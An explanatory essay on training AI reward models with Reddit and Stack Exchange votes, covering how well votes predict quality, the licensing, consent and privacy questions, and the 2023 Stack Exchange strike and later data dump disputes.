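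With simple instructions, the general-purpose models missed more than 80 per cent of the comments that communities had valued. The researchers examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short, witty or profane comments as low-effort or unprofessional. In gaming forums it labelled inside jokes as irrelevant. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians it made the opposite mistake, accepting comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Ranking comments from least to most toxic predicted votes slightly worse than guessing, with a score of 0.45.

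The 80 per cent figure overstates the problem. The instructions asked whether a comment was in the top 5 per cent, so a cautious model would answer no most of the time, but half of the test comments were in that group. The general-purpose models also answered only yes or no, which tends to lower their AUROC compared with a classifier that gives graded scores. But small language models trained on the votes also gave one-word answers, and they still reached an AUROC of about 0.7 when they could see the preceding comment. Training on a community's votes therefore seems to give a real advantage, at least over GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since surpassed.

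Goyal and colleagues conclude that quality depends on the community and that one reward model for a whole platform may be inadequate. Their results support this only modestly. A classifier trained on all 15 subreddits together scored 0.73, almost the same as classifiers trained on each subreddit separately. Much of what earns votes on Reddit seems to be common to many communities. Timing, visibility and bandwagons, which aren't in the text, also affect votes, as the researchers acknowledge. This may be one reason why even their best classifier reached only 0.74.

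### Judging answers that nobody voted on

Forum members vote on posts by other people, but a reward model usually has to judge text by a chatbot. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) found that votes on human posts can be a poor guide to judging chatbot text. They trained a small reward model on answers to about 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, using only upvotes to decide which answers were better. The model gave low scores to ChatGPT's answers, although paid human judges preferred ChatGPT's answer to the most upvoted human one by 57 to 43 per cent.

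They then wrote 500 difficult research questions, had several AI systems answer them, and asked at least three annotators to compare each pair of answers. The upvote model agreed with the majority in 38.3 per cent of cases, when guessing would have given 50. In comparisons between GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT, the annotators preferred GPT-4 94 per cent of the time, and the upvote model agreed with them in 28 per cent of cases. On another set of AI-written answers, choosing the longer one matched human preferences 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 per cent for the upvote model.

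The model did worse than guessing on the research questions, so it must have learned something misleading. The researchers suspected the unfamiliar style of AI-written answers, noise in the votes and the shortage of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. They added training pairs to cover these gaps, such as on-topic answers against off-topic ones and answers backed by search results against unsupported ones. With all the additions, agreement rose to 66.8 per cent, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4.

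This shows that a small model trained on Stack Exchange members' votes extrapolated badly to a kind of writing the members had never judged. It doesn't show that they dislike good chatbot answers, because nobody asked them. Wang and colleagues' much larger models, trained on votes from the same network, judged responses well, so the failure isn't inevitable. But when a reward model gives a chatbot's answer a low score, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the voters would have agreed.

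### A local vote as a general standard

A member who upvotes a joke in a gaming forum or a carefully sourced answer on r/AskHistorians is applying that forum's standards. Unless the developer keeps the forum's name in the training data, as Kumar and colleagues did, both votes become examples of a better response in general. The model may apply those standards when helping someone who has never visited either forum write a letter to a landlord.

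This limits what a developer can claim about a model trained on such votes. The voters are not a sample of the public, and nothing ensures that they resemble the people who will use the model. Pollsters can correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but a developer who receives only a net score can't do this because the score doesn't show who voted. The developer can still publish which communities it used and why, and have the model's eventual users compare its answers. Askell and colleagues published their list of communities, so outsiders can question it.

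Whose judgment the votes record also affects whom a developer would need to consult. Even if unrepresentative voters have a weaker claim to a say, they have knowledge that the developer lacks. Members of r/AskHistorians, for example, can explain what they reward and when a high score is misleading. But they have no special authority over how a chatbot should answer strangers on other subjects, and the developer, not the members, chose to use their votes for that purpose.

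## Did the authors and voters agree to this use?

Members of Stack Exchange and Reddit accepted terms before they could post or vote, so whether they agreed to AI training depends first on what those terms cover. The terms discuss members' writing at length but hardly mention votes.

### What authors licensed

An author on Stack Exchange keeps the copyright in an answer and licenses it to the public under CC BY-SA, in version 4.0 for posts since May 2018. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) explains the terms of that version. Anyone may copy, share and adapt the answer, in whole or in part and in any medium. People who share it must credit the author, name the licence and mark any changes. If they share an adapted version, they must release it under the same licence or an equivalent one. They may not add restrictions, which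 is why members objected when Stack Exchange attached a condition to downloads of its data dump in 2024. Anyone who breaks these terms loses the permission and infringes copyright if they keep using the answer in ways that need it, unless a legal exception covers the use.

The permission is also irrevocable. Under Creative Commons' *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International* license, an author can stop distributing an answer, but people who already have it keep their rights. Stack Overflow's terms also make contributions "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". ABC News reported that the company relied on this term when it suspended members who had tried to delete their posts.

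Reddit uses its own licence rather than an open one. Under the user agreement that Reddit (2024) filed with the state of California, authors keep ownership of their posts but give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy, adapt and distribute them. Reddit can pass this licence on to other companies. Authors also waive any claim to attribution, so they can't demand credit as Stack Exchange authors can. The licence includes "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models".

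Reddit added the example of AI training to its user agreement in August 2024, after making deals with Google and OpenAI, and said the change illustrated the licence's scope. If Reddit is right, members who posted under the earlier wording had already licensed AI training, although the agreement hadn't mentioned it.

Developers without a Reddit contract face different terms. *PETLP* (2025), a paper on privacy in research with social media data, quotes the rules for Reddit's API, which give no right to train models on posts "without the express permission of rightsholders in the applicable User Content". The rightsholders are normally the posts' authors, so a developer using the API formally needs their permission, while a company that pays Reddit does not.

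The Stanford researchers who made the SHP-2 dataset quote the same clause in its documentation. To justify using Reddit data, they say they scraped public posts under "a historical version" of the API terms, "without any direct communication or written agreements with Reddit". They add that researchers widely use Reddit datasets and that the legality of training varies by country. These may be good reasons to think the collection was lawful, but none of them is about whether authors or voters agreed.

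### Does training trigger the licence's conditions?

A CC licence binds a developer only if the developer needed copyright permission. Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes the licences, stresses this because many countries have copyright exceptions that permit at least some AI training.

Szkalej and Senftleben explain that in the EU, research organisations may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and no contract can override that right. Other developers may do so unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use. CC licences don't limit these exceptions, so a developer who relies on an exception doesn't have to credit the author or apply a matching licence. In the US, the test is whether the use is fair. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, though one warned that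 many other cases could end differently.

Even a developer who needs permission may never have to give credit. According to Creative Commons, the credit and same-licence conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. A company that trains a reward model on Stack Exchange answers and keeps the model to itself has probably shared neither.

Publishing a dataset is a clearer case, because it usually means reprinting the answers. For Stack Exchange pairs, SHP-2 includes the username and profile link of each answer's author, so publishers can credit them, but voters appear only as a score. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that a publisher who drops the licence from such a dataset may also create legal problems for developers who use it, because the EU exceptions depend on lawful access.

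It is harder to say whether a published model is itself an adaptation. Szkalej and Senftleben think it usually isn't, because a model consists of numbers and the same-licence condition applies only to material that retains protected parts of the original. Courts have since disagreed on the related question of whether models contain copies of their training material. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures because it did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce.

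A reward model outputs only a score, so it can't repeat anyone's answer to a user. But Askell and colleagues also trained their models to reproduce the better posts word for word, which makes it more plausible that the models retain some of the text.

Szkalej and Senftleben describe a way to extend the same-licence condition to models. Authors in the EU could reserve their rights against commercial text and data mining, then permit training on condition that developers release the resulting model on the same terms. This would restrict a freedom that CC licences were designed not to limit. Supporters of open licences have reason to disagree about whether the restriction is justified, since some value the licences for spreading knowledge and others for stopping companies from enclosing it.

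Creative Commons has so far left the licences unchanged. It tells developers they can choose to follow the conditions by linking to the source of their dataset and, if they share a model trained on CC BY-SA material, releasing it under the same licence, though this will often go further than the law requires. Its *CC License Guidance*, published in September 2026, still advises authors to choose the most flexible licence that meets their goals, because a stricter one may get in the way of human readers without stopping AI developers. Authors can guarantee that no AI system will use their work only by keeping it to themselves.

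### CC signals

Creative Commons has been trying since June 2025 to create an option between open sharing and withdrawal. Its first proposal, CC signals, was a set of standard preferences that people could attach to their work. Besides credit, they could ask for money or help in kind for the creator or the wider ecosystem, or limit use to open-source models, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The organisation's general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, acknowledged at the launch that "a single preference, uniquely expressed, is inconsequential", but hoped that preferences would carry more weight if many people expressed the same few. Creative Commons planned a first test version for November 2025.

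The people Creative Commons consulted objected that preferences without enforcement don't shift power, and its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) accepts the criticism. A month later, in *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), the organisation decided that credit must be a requirement and announced work on a legal tool. The tool would let the keeper of an openly shared collection set conditions for access, with heavier conditions for bulk users and none for public interest uses. The organisation's *cc signals* page reports that people at a meeting in Chicago in November 2026 were still refining the tool, and that an alpha version should follow in early 2027.

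It is uncertain how much this would help forum members. Credit is easiest to give when a chatbot looks up a particular page and can link to it. Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) concedes that, for what a model learned in training, crediting individual parts of the data "can be challenging", although the organisation blames developers' design choices for some of the difficulty. The access tool would let whoever keeps the collection set the conditions. On a forum that could well be the platform, so authors and voters would depend on it to ask for the terms they want.

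### Does any licence reach a vote?

A voter can license a vote only if the law treats it as property, and copyright law probably doesn't. EU copyright law protects works that reflect their author's free and creative choices. The US Supreme Court, in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), required at least a little creativity and found none in an alphabetical telephone directory. An upvote expresses a judgment, but the voter can express it only by choosing between two buttons.

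The best contrary argument comes from American cases about estimates. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), a federal appeals court protected the coin prices in a dealers' newsletter because its staff had used expertise and judgment to set them. Voters use judgment too, and some are experts. But the newsletter's staff weighed many pieces of evidence to produce their own figure, whereas a forum score is simply the votes added up. The comparison gives little support to a person who clicked an arrow, though it might help someone who had designed an elaborate rating.

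If a vote isn't a work, the voter has nothing to license and no conditions to enforce, and control lies with whoever holds the database. EU law gives database makers who have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents a 15-year right to stop others from extracting a substantial part. Creative Commons explains that a CC licence on a database can cover this right as well as any copyright in the structure and contents. The maker grants that permission, not the voter. Licences before version 4.0 treated the right less consistently. Some national editions of version 3.0 waived the licence conditions where only the database right applied, while the international edition did not address the right directly, according to Creative Commons' *4.0/License subject matter*.

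A platform's claim to this right over votes is doubtful. Members cast the votes and the platform pays to collect, store and display them, which supports the claim. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that money spent on creating data doesn't count, and a rival could argue that the platform creates the votes by running the voting system. Stack Exchange and Reddit would probably first need to show that a European subsidiary was the maker of the database, because both are American companies and the directive reserves the right for makers based in the EU.

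Platforms can still control votes by contract and by deciding who gets access. Reddit's user agreement defines "Content" as information, text, links and other materials, without mentioning votes. The company could argue that a vote is information created through a member's account. But Reddit's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists voting under "Actions You Take", apart from "Public Content You Submit". Under the policy, Reddit aggregates information such as voting ratios before sharing it. Reddit has also promised never to license content that isn't public, though the examples in ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* are private messages and mail to moderators, not votes. According to these sources, Reddit may license posts for AI training and may share vote totals, but none clearly states that voters have agreed to the use of their votes for training.

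### What privacy law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people whether or not they own it, so it can apply where copyright doesn't. A post under a username is usually personal data if someone can link the username to a person.

Whether a vote is personal data depends on who holds it. Reddit's record that a particular account upvoted a particular comment reveals an opinion. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, in a case about comments that a bank's shareholders and creditors had sent to an EU agency. It also held that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A developer who receives only a total of 11 votes normally has no reasonable way to identify the voters.

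The vote total may still be personal data about the author, whose work it rates. In *Nowak* (2017), the court treated an examiner's comments on an exam script as information about the candidate as well as the examiner. Oddly, the voters whose judgment trained the model may have a weaker privacy claim over the total than the author whose work they judged.

Posts and votes in some forums, such as the eating disorder groups that Gerard and Volkova studied, can reveal a person's health. The GDPR allows the use of such information only on narrow grounds, one of which is that the person has manifestly made it public. In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court of Justice held that clicking a "Like" button doesn't meet this test unless the user has deliberately chosen to show the click to everyone. An upvote would be even less likely to meet it if the forum hides who cast it.

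For ordinary personal data, a company doesn't need consent if it can rely on a "legitimate interest". The company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh that aim. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can use this basis in some cases. It told regulators to consider what people could reasonably have expected when they shared their data, and warned that data being public isn't enough to show that they could have expected this use.

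The main rulings since then concern Meta. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop the company from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It ruled in urgent proceedings and gave weight to the fact that Meta had announced its plan and let users object. In Brazil, which has a similar law, the regulator banned such training in July 2024, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais. It lifted the ban the next month after Meta agreed to tell users and give them a simpler way to object.

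These decisions favour a platform that gives notice before it trains a model. They are less helpful to a developer who downloads an archive of old posts and has no contact with the people who wrote them. The GDPR relaxes the duty to notify people individually where that would take disproportionate effort, but members can't object to training they never hear about.

In February 2026, Britain's privacy regulator fined Reddit £14.47 million for unlawfully using children's personal information (Willkie, *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for failing to protect children’s data*, 2026). The case was not about AI training, but the regulator found many children under 13 on the site, so Reddit's archive very likely contains posts and votes by people too young to accept its terms.

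The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. This right can cover both the platform's copy and a developer's dataset, if the developer can still identify the person. Reddit's policy for its paying customers goes somewhat further and bars them from using any deleted post, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that Reddit cited this protection when it sued Anthropic over unlicensed use.

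Removing a comment's influence from a trained model is much harder. The European Data Protection Board considers that models are not automatically anonymous and that, in serious cases, regulators can order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model. But an individual who deletes a comment cannot expect a company to retrain its model. In *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop*, Saltman says deletion does "nothing" to finished models, even though he writes for a company that sells a deletion tool.

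Erasing a vote would usually change nothing, even if a developer did retrain. In the exchange about freelancing, the chosen reply had 11 upvotes and the rejected one had 8. If one voter withdrew an upvote from the chosen reply, it would still lead 10 to 8, and the developer would get the same training pair.

### A member who joined in 2012

People usually count consent as valid only if it is informed, specific, free and revocable. Suppose someone joined Stack Overflow in 2012, answered questions for a few years and voted on other members' answers.

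As an author, this member had real information about reuse, because posts from 2012 carry version 3.0 of CC BY-SA, which already allowed anyone to reuse them, including for profit. As a voter, the member had read that votes helped readers, rewarded authors and governed the site. Neither description mentioned training a model to imitate people's preferences, and Anthropic did not publish its method for doing this with forum votes until nine years later. It would be unfair to blame the platform for not foreseeing this in 2012, but it could have told members once it knew. Sarah Gilbert, the moderator and Cornell researcher, said in 2024 that most people don't know anyone is using their data, as ABC News reported.

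Members who posted under an open licence agreed to a general class of uses without considering AI training in particular. Open licences are general on purpose, so that a teacher or a programmer can reuse an answer without tracking down its author. Members did not give even this general permission for their votes.

Joining Stack Overflow was voluntary, but members could not join and refuse AI training. By the time the question arose, long-time members had years of work and reputation tied to the site. If they left, they would lose their reputation, but their answers would stay available.

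Members can take back little of what they contributed. The licence is irrevocable, and Stack Overflow has traditionally locked votes after a few minutes unless someone edits the post. The GDPR requires companies to make consent as easy to withdraw as to give, but a company that relies on legitimate interest never asked for consent, so members can only object to the use of their data.

By these standards the member did not consent to AI training. Defenders can reply that the standards are wrong for someone who published under an open licence, because that member accepted in advance that strangers would use the answers for purposes nobody could predict. An early version of Reddit's privacy policy similarly stated that posts "are not private". If authors could object to any unexpected use, nobody could safely rely on an open licence. Creative Commons acknowledges that people often read its licences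 as permission to train, and that this reading follows from how it designed them.

This reply is strong for Stack Exchange authors, who let anyone use their answers for any purpose and so cannot easily complain about a particular use. But the permission came with conditions, and an author who expected credit and a matching licence can reasonably feel unfairly treated when a developer provides neither, even if a copyright exception makes that lawful. Creative Commons also says it did not design the licences with AI on this scale in mind. The reply is weaker for Reddit, because members gave a broad licence to one company, which can sell content they did not offer to everyone.

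The only defense of using votes this way is that the totals were always public. Members certainly expected other people to see the totals, and perhaps to study them, so it is difficult to complain of a breach of privacy. But they voted to help the next reader, which doesn't amount to permission to train a model.

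## What happened when Stack Exchange restricted and sold access to its data?

Stack Exchange's members published their answers under an open licence, and for years the company also gave away the whole archive. The founders said early on, in a statement later quoted by a member with the username "curious", that if a site ever filled with spam, anyone could take the latest download and "go start your own site". Stack Overflow's *Introducing Stack Exchange Data Explorer* (2010) described this openness as "our contract with the community". The company then released a data dump every month. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange CC Data Now Hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) announced that the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, was hosting the files.

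The data dump includes each post's text and score, so a developer can make preference pairs from it without a contract, as Askell and colleagues did in 2021. Stack Exchange, Inc., the company that runs the network, also goes by Stack Overflow, the name of its largest site.

### Switching off the dump

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew visitors away from Stack Overflow. AI developers were also using the site's answers to build such products without paying the company for them.

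On 28 March 2023, the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told a database engineer to stop uploading the dump. The engineer, who posts as AMtwo, published a transcript of their conversation in 2024. Chandrasekar asked how long it would take to restart the uploads. AMtwo replied that it was a simple switch, but warned that members would notice a missing release and that the company should be ready to explain it. Chandrasekar then asked who was downloading the files. AMtwo said they didn't really know, because the Internet Archive doesn't require people to log in. Chandrasekar decided to disable the upload "for now so we don't forget" and to work out a plan with the community team in the coming weeks. When the company laid off AMtwo and 57 other employees on 10 May, it still hadn't told members that the uploads had stopped.

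The transcript comes from a critic of the company, who cut one exchange for brevity. But its main point matches what chief technology officer Jody Bailey told members in June 2023, that senior leaders had stopped the dump while they worked on a strategy for AI developers.

Members did hear about the plan to charge AI developers. In April, Chandrasekar told *Wired* that community platforms "absolutely should be compensated" for the data that AI developers use, so that the platforms could reinvest in their communities. When members asked about this, Philippe Beaudette, the vice president of community, answered that AI developers were denying them attribution and that they should at least benefit financially. *The data dump diversion*, a blog post by a former employee, objects that this confuses payment with credit. The licence gives authors a right to credit, which they don't get when a developer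 pays the platform.

### The strike of June 2023

The strike began over a different policy, on AI-written answers. Stack Overflow had banned answers written with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and moderators, most of them elected volunteers, were suspending people who posted them. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people on suspicion of using AI. The version of this instruction it published the next day didn't match the private one.

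The company thought that moderators were relying on unreliable AI detectors and driving newcomers away. Staff later showed moderators unpublished data to support this, and at least one moderator found some of it compelling. Other moderators replied that they mostly judged posts by signs they had learned to recognise, and that the new policy would let plausible but wrong answers pile up.

On 5 June moderators and other members published an open letter and stopped work. Some members also stopped asking, answering and voting, so the strike disrupted both moderation and the supply of new preference data. The volunteers who run SmokeDetector, a program that finds spam across the network, suspended it.

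Two days later a member noticed that the June dump was missing. AMtwo explained that the company had disabled the dump in March, well before the strike, so the decision couldn't have been retaliation. The developer news site DevClass reported that the strikers added the dump's return to their demands. Bailey said the company wanted to protect the data from being "misused by companies building LLMs" (large language models). Beaudette then announced that the company would restore the dump within days. He promised "guardrails" for large AI companies but said the company did not intend to restrict or charge community members and other responsible users.

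*The data dump diversion* reports that the company's engineers, many of whom had learned from members' posts that the dump had been stopped, helped to bring about the reversal. The blog also quotes a message in which Beaudette told staff that AI developers were reusing the data in ways the company believed "violate the spirit (if not the letter)" of the licence. If the company doubted that training broke the letter of the licence, it couldn't count on the licence to stop developers or make them pay, and controlling access was the obvious alternative. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder who no longer ran the company, welcomed the return of the dump. He said the contract with the community "should never be broken", though he also thought Creative Commons should address AI in a new version of its licence.

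### What the company conceded in August

Three representatives elected by the strikers negotiated with three staff members for several weeks in a private chat room that neither side fully controlled. They announced an agreement on 2 August 2023.

Moderators regained the power to remove AI-generated posts if they found one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. Stack Exchange formally withdrew the May policy, and Beaudette apologised to moderators who had read it as an accusation of racism. The agreement didn't require the apology. The company also published the private version of the policy and agreed not to order moderators to act against members under secret rules, except in narrow cases such as the exact criteria for detecting fraud.

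The agreement changed how the company would make future decisions. Moderators would have at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network before it took effect. Staff would ask for feedback on major changes to the sites early enough for it to influence the design. Moderators could also vote on whether the company had broken its agreement with them. Under the provisional thresholds, the vote would pass if at least a fifth of the network's 541 moderators took part and nine-tenths of those voting agreed. The company would then have to reverse what it had done and apologise publicly.

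This last provision came closest to a binding say, but it covered only breaches of the moderators' agreement and required near unanimity. On ordinary policy, the company had to listen to members but could still do as it had planned.

The company also publicly committed to maintaining the dump, the API and its online query tool free of charge. DevClass reported that the commitment came with the condition that companies building AI models should pay for access. Some members immediately objected that charging AI companies conflicted with CC BY-SA, a question the negotiators had left unresolved when they settled the strike.

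In an online poll, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, and other members voted 130 to 7. The organisers called off the strike on 7 August but let individuals decide whether to return.

### The deals with Google and OpenAI

Stack Overflow announced a partnership with Google in February 2024 and one with OpenAI in May. OpenAI would get access to members' posts through a paid service called OverflowAPI, and would help Stack Overflow with its own AI products.

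Some members responded by trying to withdraw their work. The site doesn't generally let people delete answers that others rely on, so these members edited theirs instead. Ben, a game designer, replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended him for seven days. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* reports that he concluded platforms will make money from whatever people put on them.

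One member received an email, apparently from Stack Overflow, explaining that posts become part of the collective work of everyone who has contributed to them. That is a reasonable argument for restoring an answer, since other people may have corrected it and programmers who find it through a search engine need the solution. It is a much less convincing argument for selling the answer to OpenAI, which Ben was objecting to. If the edits had survived, they would also have produced odd training data, because a later dump would have listed a protest message with the score that the original answer had earned.

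Members who objected to the deal had no comparable way to withdraw their votes, and nobody had asked them about it. The August agreement promised consultation on policies and changes to the sites but didn't mention contracts with AI developers.

### A login and a promise not to train models

On 12 July 2024 the company announced that it would stop uploading the dump to the Internet Archive. Members would instead download it from their profile pages, after logging in and accepting a condition. The new system wasn't ready, so July's release was late.

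The first version of the condition limited the file to "non-commercial use" and barred people from passing it on without permission, according to objections collected in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024). Two weeks later the company replaced that condition. In the new version, quoted in heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, downloaders confirm that the file is for their own use and for projects that don't include training a large language model. If they distribute it for such training, the company may refuse them future downloads.

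Beaudette said the company wanted to put commercial pressure on AI developers "to get them to give back to the communities whose data they consume". Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* says that developers who contribute more will get more access than those who only take. It also says that partners must credit the members who wrote the content, and that the company invests its licensing revenue in the platforms and tools those members use. The post accuses some developers of escalating their efforts to get the data without paying, including by posing as cloud providers. It promises not to restrict the legitimate activities of researchers or of communities that want a backup.

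The company pays to run the sites and was losing visitors to products built partly from the sites' content. It is hard to charge developers for a file they can download free from a library. But members have to trust the company's promise to reinvest, because the post doesn't say how much of the revenue it will spend on them.

Critics first objected to the plan on legal grounds, because CC BY-SA allows commercial use and rules out added restrictions. AMtwo argued that the company was also violating its own terms of service, which place the dump under the same licence. The first condition was very hard to defend because it forbade things the licence expressly allows.

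Whether the second condition conflicts with the licence is harder to decide. The company doesn't claim that training on the file would infringe anyone's copyright, and the only penalty it threatens is withholding later files, which CC BY-SA doesn't require it to provide. But it asks people to accept a limit on what they do with the file they already have, and the licence contains no such limit. The text file inside the download still describes the whole dump as CC BY-SA 4.0, with no exception for AI. Someone who gets a copy from another person doesn't have to accept the condition.

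The other main complaint was that the company was selling the same data it was withholding. *Save the data dump*, a campaign notice on the network's site for system administrators, argues that the company was protecting its revenue rather than the community, and didn't want AI developers to get the data for free. The company had more or less admitted that it didn't want to give AI developers the data for free, but said the revenue would help the community. Whether that is true depends on how it spends the money.

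Members also had practical objections. The Internet Archive's copy had been a safeguard against the company itself, and the new system put the only official copy under the company's control. A comment in *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process* pointed out that people could at first download only one site at a time, so getting a full copy meant repeating the process for every site in the network. A moderator called Journeyman Geek was more forgiving. He called the final version a series of "potholes and speedbumps" and the least bad compromise available. The company had consulted moderators on earlier versions this time, and by one member's account their feedback improved the plan.

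In the same discussion, Beaudette promised the moderator Journeyman Geek a full copy of the data to keep as a backup. Journeyman Geek asked for it on 8 August 2024, and a year later he had heard only that staff were checking. By then he had described the system as a way to preserve revenue and curb AI companies' appetite for data, and had wondered how an academic who didn't know the network would get a copy if he couldn't.

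### Fake posts in the dump

In August 2025, a former employee found a question about SQL Server 2027, a product that didn't exist, in the data dump for the network's database site. The answer was also nonsense, and neither post had ever appeared on the site. Members soon found similar pairs in other dumps, including a question about a novel called *Moby Trick* and advice to make cheese by leaving milk at room temperature for three days. The discussion *Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps*, on the network's policy site, Meta Stack Exchange, records what followed.

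After a week, a staff member confirmed that the company had deliberately added the posts as a watermark (a mark that helps trace copies) for "security and safety" and to discourage reuse. Staff said they had expected the community to find the posts quickly, but that announcing them would have made them less effective. In a second official answer, the company said it wanted to stop large companies from using the material without following the licence. Members gave the two answers net votes of −27 and −20.

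The watermark could do little to stop a competent AI developer. The fake posts had the same two identification numbers in every dump, so anyone who read the discussion could remove them with a line of code. They couldn't corrupt a set of preference pairs, because each fake question had only one answer. They mainly affected researchers and archivists, who spent hours checking whether the company had changed anything else.

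One critic added that the company had no mandate to police the licence, because authors had never appointed it to enforce their copyright. The critic also said that in 2021 the company had stopped taking reports about most websites that copied answers without credit. This makes it harder to believe that attribution was the main concern in 2025, when the companies under suspicion were also potential customers.

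The company added two fake posts per site to a service it had promised to maintain for members. It did so without telling them, even after a strike that was partly about unannounced changes. The company could argue that the posts were not a "major change" under the August 2023 agreement.

### Why members went on strike

In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) tried to establish what had caused the strike. They collected 15 widely noticed discussions from Meta Stack Exchange between June 2023 and September 2024, with 194 answers and 1,876 comments. They sorted these by theme and used the results to plan interviews with 14 current and former members, moderators and employees, which they held between August 2024 and April 2025.

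They conclude that AI triggered the strike but that members had lost trust in the company long before. Interviewees kept returning to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator called Monica without warning or a clear explanation. Other moderators resigned in protest. Interviewees also described vague announcements, neglected moderation tools and decisions the company made first and explained later. One former moderator said that if the AI problem had arisen in 2015, "I don't think a strike would have occurred".

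One of their complaints was about the company's proposal to let people vote without first earning reputation. The proposal followed advice from researchers who, interviewees believed, had never used the sites. These members thought the reputation threshold kept inexperienced people from deciding which answers rose to the top. Stack Overflow opened voting to everyone in 2025 anyway, through its free votes. This changed whose preferences the scores record, and the members who objected couldn't stop it.

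Most members in the study didn't seem to mind the company making money. A former moderator who had also worked for the company said many people understood the commercial side, and that the real offence was "violating the principle of sharing this data". Members mentioned projects that depended on the data dump, including one that gives people in prisons and Antarctica offline access to the answers. They also cared about credit. Another former moderator complained that after 15 years of providing data, "we are not even mentioned".

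The finding about trust is persuasive because the same grievances appear in messages that members wrote during the strike and in interviews a year or more later. The claim that there would have been no strike without those grievances is less certain, because it rests on what people think they would have done, and the conflict probably affected their memories. The researchers contacted 195 people and interviewed 14, some of whom they recruited through a chat server that moderators had set up for the strike, so the sample probably overrepresents supporters of the strike. Nearly all were long-standing, active members, so the study can't show how many occasional voters cared about the data dump or had heard of it.

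Wu and colleagues recommend that platforms give their communities binding power over decisions instead of only asking for feedback. A community representative on the company's board could have a veto over moderation policy for the whole network. A review board of members, moderators and staff could examine and approve or reject the company's data sharing with AI developers, much as an ethics committee does for research. The veto could have stopped the May 2023 order to moderators, but the closure of the data dump and the contract with OpenAI would have gone to the review board.

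They also suggest keeping the dump open and charging businesses for a faster or better-organised service. The foundation behind Wikipedia does this with Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells a version of its openly licensed content arranged for AI developers. This would respect the distinction members drew between earning money and closing the archive. It would also limit what the company could charge, because developers that need only old posts and their scores could use the free dump.

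They advise communities to prepare for the next conflict by keeping regular backups and a meeting place that the platform doesn't control. They ask AI developers to follow a community's rules on attribution and to show how they use its data.

### Leaving, and copying the archive

Some members followed the founders' old advice and moved to other sites. The best-known is Codidact, a question-and-answer platform run by a non-profit. Volunteers started it after the events of 2019, and more people joined because of the strike. Members keep full rights over their content and help decide how the platform develops. Codidact also asks AI companies' programs not to collect its data, though one interviewee observed that this works only with companies that choose to comply.

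Codidact hasn't replaced Stack Exchange. Codidact's volunteers live in different time zones and have other jobs, and some interviewees found the site's design dated. The licence would have let the volunteers copy Stack Exchange's whole archive, but they had too few people to maintain it and imported little. One founder of a new site told the researchers that communities fragment rather than migrate, and members who stayed on Stack Exchange said it still had more people to answer their questions.

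Copying Stack Overflow's archive proved easier than moving its community to another site. Mendhak, a developer who wanted a copy in case the site disappeared, was surprised to find that all of its questions and answers came to about 70 gigabytes when compressed. Each quarter, volunteers download the official files and share them as one collection through BitTorrent. Many people's computers each hold a copy, so closing a single website would not delete the collection.

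Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) is back on the Internet Archive and contains 91.6 gigabytes of data from across the network. The volunteers publish their own checksums, short codes that show whether a file has changed, because they say the company has quietly altered the official ones. They also keep a list of known watermarks, though they hadn't found any in this release when they posted it. A later collection, *Stack Exchange data dump* on Hugging Face, runs to the end of March 2026.

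Anyone can get either collection without promising not to train a language model, so an AI developer can still obtain the archive, including the scores, without paying the company or accepting its condition. The volunteers have preserved open access for researchers and, as a consequence of the licence they were defending, also for the AI companies that many strikers resented.

### What remained of the settlement in 2026

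In August 2023, the strikers got most of what they had asked for. The company withdrew the AI policy and published the private version of it, and moderators went back to removing AI-generated answers. The later disputes were over data and didn't reopen the one over the AI policy.

The promises about data lasted less well. The company has kept its central commitment, since it still produces a dump and doesn't charge members for it. But people can no longer download it anonymously from an independent library, and at the end of 2025 the instructions in Stack Exchange's help page *Data dumps* still included ticking the box about AI training. The condition probably hasn't been much of a deterrent. In one of the *Questions tagged [data-dump]* on Meta Stack Exchange, a member had to ask in 2025 whether the company had ever refused anyone a later download.

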